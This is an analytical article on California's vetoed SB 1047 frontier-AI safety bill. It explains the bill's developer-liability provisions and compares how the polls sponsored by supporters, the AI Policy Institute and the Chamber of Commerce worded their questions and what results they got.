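# Polling on developer liability for catastrophic AI harms in the California SB 1047 debate

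## What SB 1047 would have made developers liable for

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. It would have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models and let the state sue a company that failed to meet them. Supporters and opponents both paid for opinion polls during the debate, and reported support ranged from 28% to more than 75%.

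The polls bear on the wider question of developer liability, which is a company's legal duty to answer in court for harm connected with an AI model it built. Most of the headline figures measure whether people favoured a bill after hearing a description of it, and only a few questions asked about liability itself. To judge either kind of question, readers need some knowledge of what the bill would have made developers liable for.

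### Which models, which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds. A June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the duties would have applied mainly to models that did not yet exist.

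The bill covered catastrophes it called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted too if a model caused it while acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

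For a harm to count, the model had to cause or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a larger software system if the model had not materially contributed to that system's dangerous abilities.

### From the duty to the court order

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and respond to what it found. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. Yearly duties would have included an outside audit from 2026 and a compliance statement to the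 Attorney General. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), within 72 hours.

The standard for the safeguards was reasonable care, which the campaign for the bill explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other firms would have made industry practice important. For example, a developer would have struggled to defend not testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks if all its rivals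 ran such tests.

A developer could have violated the bill by being careless about safeguards, by missing a procedural duty such as the 72-hour deadline, or by releasing a model despite an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The prohibition on such releases did not mention care, so a developer that tested diligently but misjudged the result might still have breached it. A court would probably have used much the same evidence to decide whether a developer had been careless and whether the risk was unreasonable.

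Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these safety duties. Victims of an attack gained no new right to sue. If the Attorney General won, the court could order:

- A civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power that went into training the model, rising to 30% for a later violation. This main penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety.
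- An injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) or a declaration of the parties' legal position, with no requirement of harm.
- Money damages, punitive damages, legal costs and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

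### Fault, strict liability and action before harm

Under fault-based liability, a developer pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts have long applied strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives. A civil penalty is money a violator pays to the state, and the amount is based on a formula in the statute rather than on the victims' losses. In pre-harm enforcement, the state acts against a developer for unsafe practices before any catastrophe has happened.

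SB 1047 would have based liability mainly on fault, so a careful developer would not have been liable merely because its model was involved in a disaster. The bill also included civil penalties and allowed limited enforcement before any harm occurred, through injunctions and the imminent-threat clause.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that led the opposition, described the bill in terms closer to strict liability. In a letter quoted in the June committee analysis, the Chamber objected that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not fall "automatically" on a developer who could not have foreseen it. This objection is weak against the final text, since a developer who could not have foreseen a misuse would have had a good defence to a charge of carelessness.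 It was stronger against the earlier version the Chamber was addressing, which demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety. Part of the objection applies however the bill is worded, because a duty to guard against other people's crimes costs a developer money even if it never loses a case. How much of that cost developers should bear is a policy question that the reasonable-care standard does not settle.

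### A power grid and $600 million

Supporters often cited the risk of a blackout. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported backers' fears that a model could shut down the power grid, and ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Republican Assemblymember Devon Mathis raised the same possibility when the Assembly voted. Suppose SB 1047 had become law and an attacker used a covered model to disable part of California's grid in 2027. The attack kills nobody but causes $600 million in damage, and the computing power used to train the model cost $150 million.

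If an attack on a power grid involved a model large enough to be covered by SB 1047 and caused more than $500 million in damage, the Attorney General would first check the case against the bill's definitions. A power grid counts as critical infrastructure, but the model must also have conducted the attack or given precise instructions for it. If it had only explained in general terms how grid control systems work, or repeated a manual that anyone could find online, the developer would argue that the damage was not a critical harm under the bill.

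The main question in the case would be whether the developer was at fault. The state might use evidence that the company skipped tests for cyberattack assistance that it had promised in its protocol, or that managers ignored an internal finding of the weakness before release. The state would probably lose if the developer had tested thoroughly, its safeguards matched the best in the industry, and the attacker had found a way around them that nobody anticipated. Under a strict-liability rule, that developer would be liable even without being at fault.

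The state would also have had to link the developer's carelessness to the blackout. The main penalty clause covers a violation that "causes" harm, while the definition of critical harm includes harm that a model "materially enabled". The developer's lawyers would have relied on the narrower word, "causes", to argue that the attacker's deliberate crime caused the damage, rather than the developer's lapse. Because the governor vetoed the bill, no court had to decide the question.

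The penalty clause covers a developer's failure to guard against critical harm if that failure damages property, even if no critical harm occurs. A developer could therefore have been penalized for an attack that caused $400 million in damage, if poor safeguards against something worse had let it through. Describing the bill as liability for damage above $500 million omits such cases.

For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the penalty could have reached $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, or 2.5% and 7.5% of a $600 million loss. Damages could have been far larger, but the final text does not specify whose losses the Attorney General could recover. The June version, as the committee summarised it, provided for damages to "persons aggrieved". California law allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone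 would not have been enough.

Under ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, the grid's owner could already sue the developer for negligence. The owner would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the loss. The campaign's overview called reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort liability, and *Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator who writes as thezvi, called it the default in common law. The campaign had an interest in stressing continuity with existing law, and a negligence suit could still be hard to win because courts may hesitate to hold a company responsible to strangers for a third party's crime. The bill would have added a public plaintiff, a statutory duty aimed at catastrophic misuse, written protocols and test records to serve as evidence, penalties, and the possibility of an injunction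 before any damage. It would have left existing claims intact, so the grid's owner could have sued regardless of what the Attorney General did.

### The amendments of 15 August 2024

Polls conducted before mid-August 2024 describe an earlier version of the bill. By then, the bill had cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. The table compares the earlier version, mainly as the June committee analysis summarised it, with the final text.

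| Provision | Before 15 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board and the existing Government Operations Agency |
| False compliance statements | Penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10%, later 30%, of development cost excluding labour; no harm condition in the committee's summary | Up to 10%, later 30%, of computing cost; only after harm or with an imminent threat |
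| Injunctions | Could include shutdown or deletion of a model, but only after harm or with an imminent threat | Available for a violation without that condition; no mention of shutdown or deletion |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care meant that a developer would have had to defend its own conduct rather than vouch, to some degree, for the model. Dropping the perjury penalty removed the threat of criminal prosecution over the compliance paperwork. With the Division eliminated, developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports instead of sending it the full documents.

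MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reported that the amendments limited the Attorney General's civil actions mostly to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, but left injunctions available. The final text applied this limit to the main penalty. If a developer had written no safety protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order one, but could not have collected the main penalty until the failure hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger.

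In July, the bill still allowed courts to order a model modified, fully shut down or deleted, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The final text names none of these orders, but its general wording on injunctions and other relief does not rule them out.

A respondent who heard in July about a new regulator, or about penalties for unsafe practices that had caused no harm, would have been judging provisions that the final bill lacked. The California Chamber of Commerce did not change its position after the amendments. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators in late August, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said that fine-tuning could not fix it.

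### From introduction to veto, and who paid for the polls

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 18 June: the Assembly's privacy committee hears the bill and proposes mandatory audits, among other changes.
- 15 August: Wiener's amendments narrow the bill.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate approves the Assembly's version, 30–9.
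- 29 September: Newsom vetoes the bill, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size.

Early accounts give different counts for the last two votes. For the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced 49–15. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the same office, gave 29–9 for the Senate vote. The timeline uses the official totals.

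Four organisations sponsored the polls, and each had a position on regulation before polling voters. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists two of them among the bill's co-sponsors, which in California can include outside groups that promote a bill in the legislature.

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, co-sponsored the bill and stood to gain from figures that showed public support.
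- Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group concerned with economic policy and corporate power, was also a co-sponsor and had the same interest in the result.
- The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that polls Americans on AI and argues for government action against its risks, was not a co-sponsor but favoured regulation of this kind.
- The California Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill defeated, and the alert it issued with its allies noted that many of their members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, a sign that AI companies were among those it spoke for.

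## The polls by supporters of the bill and by the AI Policy Institute

AIPI polled Californians about AI safety law before SB 1047 existed. On 25 and 26 October 2023, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that later co-sponsored SB 1047, surveyed 1,105 people in the state about SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener had introduced this outline bill that September as a forerunner of SB 1047. The respondents came from web panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys online.

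AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, released that November, reports views on provisions of SB 294 and on AI in general, but has no figure for the bill as a whole. In the poll, 74% wanted companies to have to test and certify powerful AI models, and 7% did not. Support was 76% among both Democrats and Republicans and 68% among independents. The poll also found that 63% favoured liability for harm from AI and 60% did not trust technology executives to regulate the industry themselves.

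AIPI wrote in the release that preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism and cyberattacks was a top priority for 71% of Californians. The number appears to come from MaxDiff, a technique in which respondents see two policy goals at a time and choose between them. If so, respondents chose this goal in 71% of the comparisons that included it, which is different from 71% of people ranking it near the top.

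### David Binder Research, May 2024

The first SB 1047 poll ran from 18 to 22 May 2024, the week the Senate passed the bill. POLITICO's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that it was commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), the firm chose 800 likely voters from the state's voter file based on their voting history, then screened them for how likely they were to vote in November. It reached them by mobile phone, landline, email and text message, in English and Spanish.

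Respondents learned of a proposal to require California companies building the next generation of the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. A company that failed to test or to add the safeguards could be "held accountable by the Attorney General".

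Support was 77%, including 55% who supported the proposal strongly. It was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents. After the firm gave the same voters more information about the bill's core provisions, support rose to 82%.

David Binder Research's summary omits the share of voters who opposed the proposal and the wording of the extra information they were given. Without that wording, it is hard to tell whether support rose to 82% because people liked the bill more as they learned more about it, or only because they were responding to a second, longer account of its merits. The 77% is easier to assess because the summary includes the text voters were given. That text describes the bill's provisions on testing, safeguards and the role of the Attorney General reasonably well. It leaves out the size of the penalties, the new regulator and the perjury penalty, which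 opponents were attacking at the time.

The printed description also refers only to "the proposal," not to SB 1047. POLITICO nevertheless reported a month later that 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047. This shorthand is understandable because the description clearly matched Wiener's bill, but few of these voters probably had an opinion on SB 1047 by name.

### AIPI's polls of July and August 2024

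AIPI surveyed 1,000 Californians through web panels on 9 July. To make the sample resemble the population, it counted some answers more heavily than others, based on education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) lists the questions and overall percentages.

In its opening question, AIPI named SB 1047 and described it as a law that would require developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. AIPI then presented supporters' argument that California had to make sure developers took precautions because future models could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. It also presented opponents' argument that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of the state, and hurt small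 developers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use) the most. In AIPI's summary, opponents also accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering".

Of the respondents, 59% supported the policy, 20% opposed it and 22% answered "not sure" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). AIPI's *New Poll* called this an overwhelming majority, and *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, used similar language. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one, but the word "overwhelming" somewhat obscures the fact that two in five respondents did not support the bill even after hearing it described.

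Support divided more along party lines than in the May poll. It was 71% among Democrats, 51% among independents and 44% among Republicans, a third of whom opposed the bill. Support was 11 points lower among Democrats and 29 points lower among Republicans than David Binder Research had found in May. Arguments about red tape and departing companies may have appealed more to Republicans, though the two polls also differed in whom they sampled and how. AIPI (2024) found 43% support among Black respondents and 61% among white respondents, while David Binder Research had found 82% in both groups. Black Californians are a small share of the state's population, so AIPI's figure for them probably rests on a few dozen people and deserves little weight.

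After the opening question, AIPI asked about individual parts of the bill without presenting any arguments. Safety measures for advanced models drew 74% support, and an emergency shutdown capability drew 73%. Support was lower for the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator (53%), a duty on cloud computing companies to track who was building AI models (59%), and a public computing platform for research (54%). The opening description had left out these three parts. Including them might have lowered the overall figure, but perhaps not by much, since only 13% opposed the Division and 34% were unsure about it. AIPI's release also seems to misreport support for making companies test large models for catastrophic capabilities, giving 73% where the topline has 67%.

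AIPI has an interest in results of this kind. Its release describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and says AIPI will use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. That does not make the July numbers wrong. AIPI published its questions, so readers can check the wording, and it included opponents' arguments in the main question. But because of AIPI's mission, readers have reason to trust the topline over the press release where the two differ.

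The next AIPI poll, of 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August, found 65% in support and 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 62% among independents and 57% among Republicans. AIPI designed much of the survey around amendments sought by Anthropic, an AI developer that wanted the bill narrowed. Respondents favored keeping the Frontier Model Division over removing it by 56% to 16%, and opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols by 51% to 25%. Wiener's amendments of 15 August went against the majority on both points.

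AIPI presented the 65% as support for the bill "as currently written", but few respondents can have known what the current text said. They were reacting to a short description of testing and liability, much as in July. Another 55% result was for the view that the bill should not be moderated, but that answer also gave a reason, that AI is increasingly powerful and calls for putting safety first. Someone who agreed with the reason but had no opinion on the amendments would probably have chosen that answer too.

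The same release contains a 70% figure that is easy to confuse with AIPI's later result. In early August, 70% of respondents agreed more with the supporters' arguments, and 16% agreed more with the opponents'. Support for the bill itself was five points lower than the 70% in the same poll.

AIPI's third SB 1047 poll found 70% support for the bill itself, and the institute released it under a headline beginning "7 in 10 Californians Support SB1047". *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), the 28 August edition of POLITICO's California newsletter, reported that the survey was out that day, in the week of the Assembly vote. The release is also sometimes dated 16 August, but the newsletter is better evidence of publication because it was reporting that day's news. The earlier date may be that of the fieldwork or a draft of the web page, but neither date establishes when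 people answered the questions.

Whether the poll was conducted before or after the amendments of 15 August may have made little difference, because AIPI again described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm, which was true of both versions. But because the field dates are uncertain, the 70% cannot be cited as evidence that voters preferred the amended bill.

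### YouGov, September 2024

Economic Security Project Action, which called itself a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the last poll from the supporters' side. YouGov, an online polling company, surveyed 1,136 registered voters across the United States from 11 to 13 September, after the legislature had passed the bill. Economic Security Project Action's announcement quoted the director of Economic Security California Action.

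Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used David Binder Research's description almost word for word in its question on support for the bill. YouGov added an introduction explaining that California's legislature had recently passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies were based in the state. Of those who answered, 78% supported the bill (54% strongly and 24% somewhat), 12% opposed it, and 10% were not sure. The sponsor's headline figure of 80% came from a separate question on whether Newsom should sign the bill.

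Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presented the national results as consistent with the 77% in California. Two pollsters got almost the same result using different methods and populations, which makes it less likely that the May figure was a fluke of one sample. But both polls used the same paragraph to describe the bill, so any bias in its wording would have affected both results, and the second poll cannot show whether the description was balanced.

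### How the descriptions differed

In the questions they reported, David Binder Research and YouGov gave respondents vivid examples of catastrophe but mentioned no drawbacks of the bill or objections to it. Respondents heard that companies would test dangerous products and make them safer, and that the state would step in if they did not, so approval was the obvious response. Such a question can show whether voters like a bill's stated purpose, but it is a poor guide to how they would divide after opponents spent money making their case.

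AIPI's wording was a harder test, and support was lower, at 59% in July compared with 77% in May. The difference cannot be attributed to the opposing arguments alone, because AIPI also drew on web panels instead of the voter file, named the bill, mentioned liability and asked its question seven weeks later. To isolate the effect of the arguments, a pollster would have to present them to only a random half of one sample, and none of the published results for these polls comes from such an experiment.

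AIPI's version of the opposing case also had weaknesses. It included the claim that supporters were fear mongering, which attacks their motives and may have made some respondents think less of the opponents. AIPI left out the Chamber of Commerce's main legal objection, that developers would be liable for misuse they could not control, so respondents had to think of it themselves. AIPI told them that the bill would create liability, but the arguments it gave against the bill were mostly about innovation and companies leaving California.

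Other omissions probably reduced support for the bill. AIPI did not mention the bill's $100 million threshold, though it did tell respondents that opponents thought small developers would suffer most. Knowing the threshold would have given respondents a reason to doubt that argument. The July bill also allowed penalties before any harm occurred, but the description tied liability to harm that had already happened, which made the bill sound milder than it was.

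The descriptions also differed on enforcement. David Binder Research and YouGov named the Attorney General but used the phrase "held accountable", which could mean anything from a warning letter to a lawsuit. AIPI used the word "liability" and limited it to developers that had failed to take appropriate precautions, which is close to the bill's fault-based standard. AIPI did not say who could sue, so some respondents may have imagined victims suing a developer, a right the bill did not create.

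### How many statewide polls gave both sides

After Newsom vetoed the bill, the journalist Garrison Lovely used these polls to argue that it had been popular. In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, an opinion article for The Guardian, Lovely (2024) wrote that six statewide polls had presented arguments for and against SB 1047, and that all of them found strong majorities in support. He added that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted the surveys he cited.

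Three of the eight known surveys of Californians on SB 1047 have not come up yet. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported a September survey that the institute wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. USC's *State poll* (2024) described a survey of 1,685 likely voters by researchers at the University of Southern California and two California State University campuses. The Latino Community Foundation's *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024) announced a survey limited to Latino voters, and Economic Security Project Action quoted the survey's result on the bill.

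| Survey | Fieldwork in 2024 | Arguments from both sides? | Result on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | Not in the published question | 77% support |
| AIPI | 9 July | Yes | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | Yes | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| AIPI | Unclear; released 28 August | Probably | 70% support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Reported in August | Opponents' arguments only | 28% support, 46% oppose |
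| USC and partners | 12–25 September | Wording not in the release | 56.9% support, 14.7% oppose |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | Yes | 62% support, 25% oppose |
| Latino Community Foundation | Released in September | Wording not in the release | 75% support among Latino voters |

Three of these polls clearly presented both sides, and AIPI's late-August poll probably did too, since it reused the July description. A count of six would have to include at least two from David Binder Research, USC and the Latino Community Foundation, none of which published an opposing argument with its result. AIPI's 2023 poll does not count because it was about SB 294, and the YouGov poll does not because it was national. Lovely discussed the poll conducted with Ball separately, as a further test of opinion. If he did not count it among the six, only AIPI's three polls from July and August remain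 of the first four.

The published evidence therefore does not support his count, although it mostly supports his broader point. Every statewide poll known to have given both sides' arguments found a majority for the bill, with support at least 37 points ahead of opposition where both figures are available. The USC survey also helps his case, because it found a majority in favour and its sponsor, a research centre at Cal State Long Beach working with USC, was not part of the campaign for the bill. However, its release does not give the question, so it cannot show how voters responded to the arguments against the bill.

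## The Chamber of Commerce poll and the poll written by both sides

Only one known statewide poll found more opposition to SB 1047 than support, and the bill's leading opponent, the California Chamber of Commerce, commissioned it. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner in the firm, reported in a memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

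A month later, AIPI polled voters using wording that its director had worked out with a critic of the bill, and 62% supported the bill. The 34-point difference between the two polls is unlikely to reflect a change in public opinion, because AIPI had also found 65% support on 4 and 5 August, just before Bold Decision began its interviews. The two polls asked very different questions.

### What the Chamber's respondents read

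The Chamber was leading a coalition against the bill on the day the interviews began, according to its news service (CalChamber, 2024). Its interest in showing low support for the bill does not by itself discredit the poll. Rosenblatt published the wording of five questions, so readers can judge them for themselves.

Bold Decision first asked how much respondents had heard about AI and whether they viewed it positively (33%) or negatively (26%). It then told them that California had long been a leader in high technology and that many people expected AI to benefit consumers everywhere. It also cited unnamed experts as saying that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The jobs figure is hard to believe, since California had only about 18 million jobs. After reading this, 80% said it was very or somewhat important for California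 to lead the AI industry.

The question about SB 1047 came next. People tend to keep their answers consistent, so respondents who had just endorsed California's lead in AI had a reason to reject a law described as a threat to it. The question also ended with "Given everything you just read", which may have reminded them of the jobs figure. Reversing the two questions for a random half of the sample can measure this order effect, but Rosenblatt reported no such test.

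It is fair to check the question against the version of the bill that existed at the time. The California Legislature's record shows no amendments between 3 July and 19 August, when the bill was amended to include the changes Wiener had announced on 15 August. Bold Decision's respondents were therefore judging the July version, which was tougher on developers than the one the legislature passed.

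Bold Decision told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The claim about a new agency was close to the truth, since the bill's July text created the Frontier Model Division, but the description overstated the Division's role. It would have reviewed developers' compliance reports, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, charged fees, and issued guidance and standards that developers had to "consider". It could also have updated the definition of a covered model from 2027. A June analysis for a California Assembly committee described its job as overseeing a process in which developers wrote their own safety programs and assessed their own risks. Bold Decision also didn't mention that the bill covered only the largest models, so respondents could easily have thought the agency would control all AI development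 in the state.

Respondents then read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not "implement orders from state bureaucrats". The poll's figure is reasonable, because a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The description of who would pay is misleading. A company that spends $100 million on computing power for one model may be young and have few employees, but most people would not call it a small startup. The July text gives the claim a little support because it lacked the $10 million minimum for companies that fine-tuned a covered model, which was added in the August amendments. Without that minimum, the rule could eventually have reached smaller firms as computing became cheaper. *Misrepresentations of California's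 AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points that opponents had misrepresented.

The reference to bureaucrats' orders also misdescribes how a company would be fined. The bill itself set out the safety duties, and only a court could have imposed a penalty for violating them. Some duties required paperwork for state officials, such as sending the Division a safety protocol, and under the July text a developer could have faced a penalty for neglecting such a duty even if nobody had been hurt. The Chamber could fairly have told voters that companies risked large fines over paperwork.

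**Companies leaving.** The last statement was that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could drive companies out of the state or the country, taking jobs and investment with them. This accurately reported what opponents said, but the bill's text cannot settle whether companies would have left. Garrison Lovely argued in The American Prospect that leaving would have achieved little, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Several researchers at leading AI companies told him it was nonsense to think firms would change their behaviour to avoid the bill. They were unnamed and spoke for themselves, but the bill's reach is a good reason to doubt a mass departure. The poll did not include this counterargument, and it used the opponents' conclusion that the regulations were "burdensome" as a plain description.

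Respondents read about the bill's costs but did not learn that it concerned catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or weapons capable of mass casualties, that companies would have to test their models, or that anyone supported the bill. The 28% who still supported it probably already knew of the bill or favoured regulating AI in general.

Rosenblatt also wrote in the summary that likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. None of the five published questions asked whether respondents had this concern. Bold Decision told respondents that some people had it and then asked about the bill, so Rosenblatt attributed to voters an argument that the pollster had supplied.

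### The dispute over the poll

The figures first appeared in POLITICO's California newsletter, shortly before the final votes in the legislature. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full results at first and added them later without announcement. Lovely obtained the wording and asked the Chamber to explain it. Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the passages on financial penalties.

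Davis's defence covers only part of the question, and it is strongest on the point least in dispute. The bill's penalty formula supports "tens of millions of dollars", and its text created a new regulator. The text does not contain the phrases "small startup companies" or "state bureaucrats", and the job losses are a forecast by opponents.

Lovely wrote in his rebuttal that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety, and if the developer had ignored its safety plan or fallen short of industry best practice. These conditions resemble those in the amended bill that the Assembly was voting on when his article appeared. The Chamber's respondents were judging the July text, which set no such condition on the main penalty. The Chamber's question was misleading about who would pay, but the threat of fines was more realistic than Lovely's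 account suggests.

Senator Wiener called it the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and said, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill told Lovely that the question was badly biased and that it was surprising opposition had reached only 46%.

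Olle also pointed out that the Chamber had failed to find a majority against the bill. This is a fair point about how persuasive the Chamber's case was, but it is weaker evidence of support for the bill, because a respondent who distrusted a one-sided question could answer "neutral" without favouring SB 1047.

### Whether it was a push poll

The survey profession uses "push poll" for something quite different from a biased survey. AAPOR (2022), the American Association for Public Opinion Research, defines push polls as telemarketing disguised as research. The callers want to persuade large numbers of voters and have little interest in measuring what they think. Typical signs are:

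- one or a few questions about a single candidate or issue, with uniformly negative or uniformly positive descriptions;
- a caller who hides or invents the name of the organisation and avoids questions about the survey;
- calls to a very large number of people, sometimes many thousands, with no random sample.

The Insights Association, a trade body for the research industry, makes the same distinction. It quotes the political analyst Stuart Rothenberg, who contrasted surveys of 500 to 1,000 people with advocacy calls to tens of thousands.

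By these standards, the Chamber's survey was not a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, asked several questions, put its name on the results and eventually published the wording. Interviewing so few people would also be a poor way to change the minds of millions of voters. The firm does conventional polling too. CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2024) reported that Bold Decision and another firm carried out the Chamber's annual voter survey that November.

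A better comparison is message testing, in which a campaign tests its arguments on a sample of voters. AAPOR accepts that such surveys may use harsh language like that in campaign advertisements, but says they should avoid false or misleading statements and treat respondents fairly. The Chamber's question made a false or misleading claim about small startups. It also did not mention both sides of the issue, which AAPOR says legitimate message testing usually does.

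"Leading question", meaning a question whose wording steers respondents towards one answer, is therefore the more exact term. A push poll would give no usable figure, whereas the Chamber's result roughly measures how voters responded to the opponents' case when they heard nothing else. That might be useful to a campaign planning its advertisements, but Rosenblatt's headline, "46% oppose SB1047 compared to just 28% support", presented the result as public opinion on the bill.

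### The wording that Colson and Ball agreed

Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who opposed SB 1047. AIPI presented the project as a response to criticism of earlier polls on the bill. The poll surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through web panels on 13 and 14 September, after the legislature had passed the bill and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

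The opening question is nearly 150 words long. Respondents read that the bill would require developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify their compliance. They also read that it would create a state board to regulate these models and allow the Attorney General to sue over violations. The opponents' argument was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' argument, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, was the one AIPI had used in July.

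The question outlines the bill as passed fairly, but the phrase "regulate these AI models" exaggerates the board's powers. In the California Legislature's final text, the board's main role was to approve regulations written by the Government Operations Agency, and IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described a body focused on auditing standards. The exaggeration would tend to put off respondents who dislike regulation. However, the question also gave the bill's full name, and the words "Safe and Secure Innovation" make the bill sound slightly more appealing.

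Later in the poll, respondents said which side's arguments they agreed with more, then answered again when given a list of prominent supporters and opponents. Support for the bill's side fell each time. The table gives the percentage for the bill or its supporters first, then the percentage against, except where AIPI's release has only the first.

| Question | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
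|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62–25 | 68 | 58 | 53 |
| Which side's arguments | 54–28 | 61–24 | Not in the release | 46–35 |
| Which side, with names listed | 48–33 | 50–32 | 45–28 | 47–38 |

The supporters on the list included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and a large service workers' union. The opponents included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many AI startups and investors.

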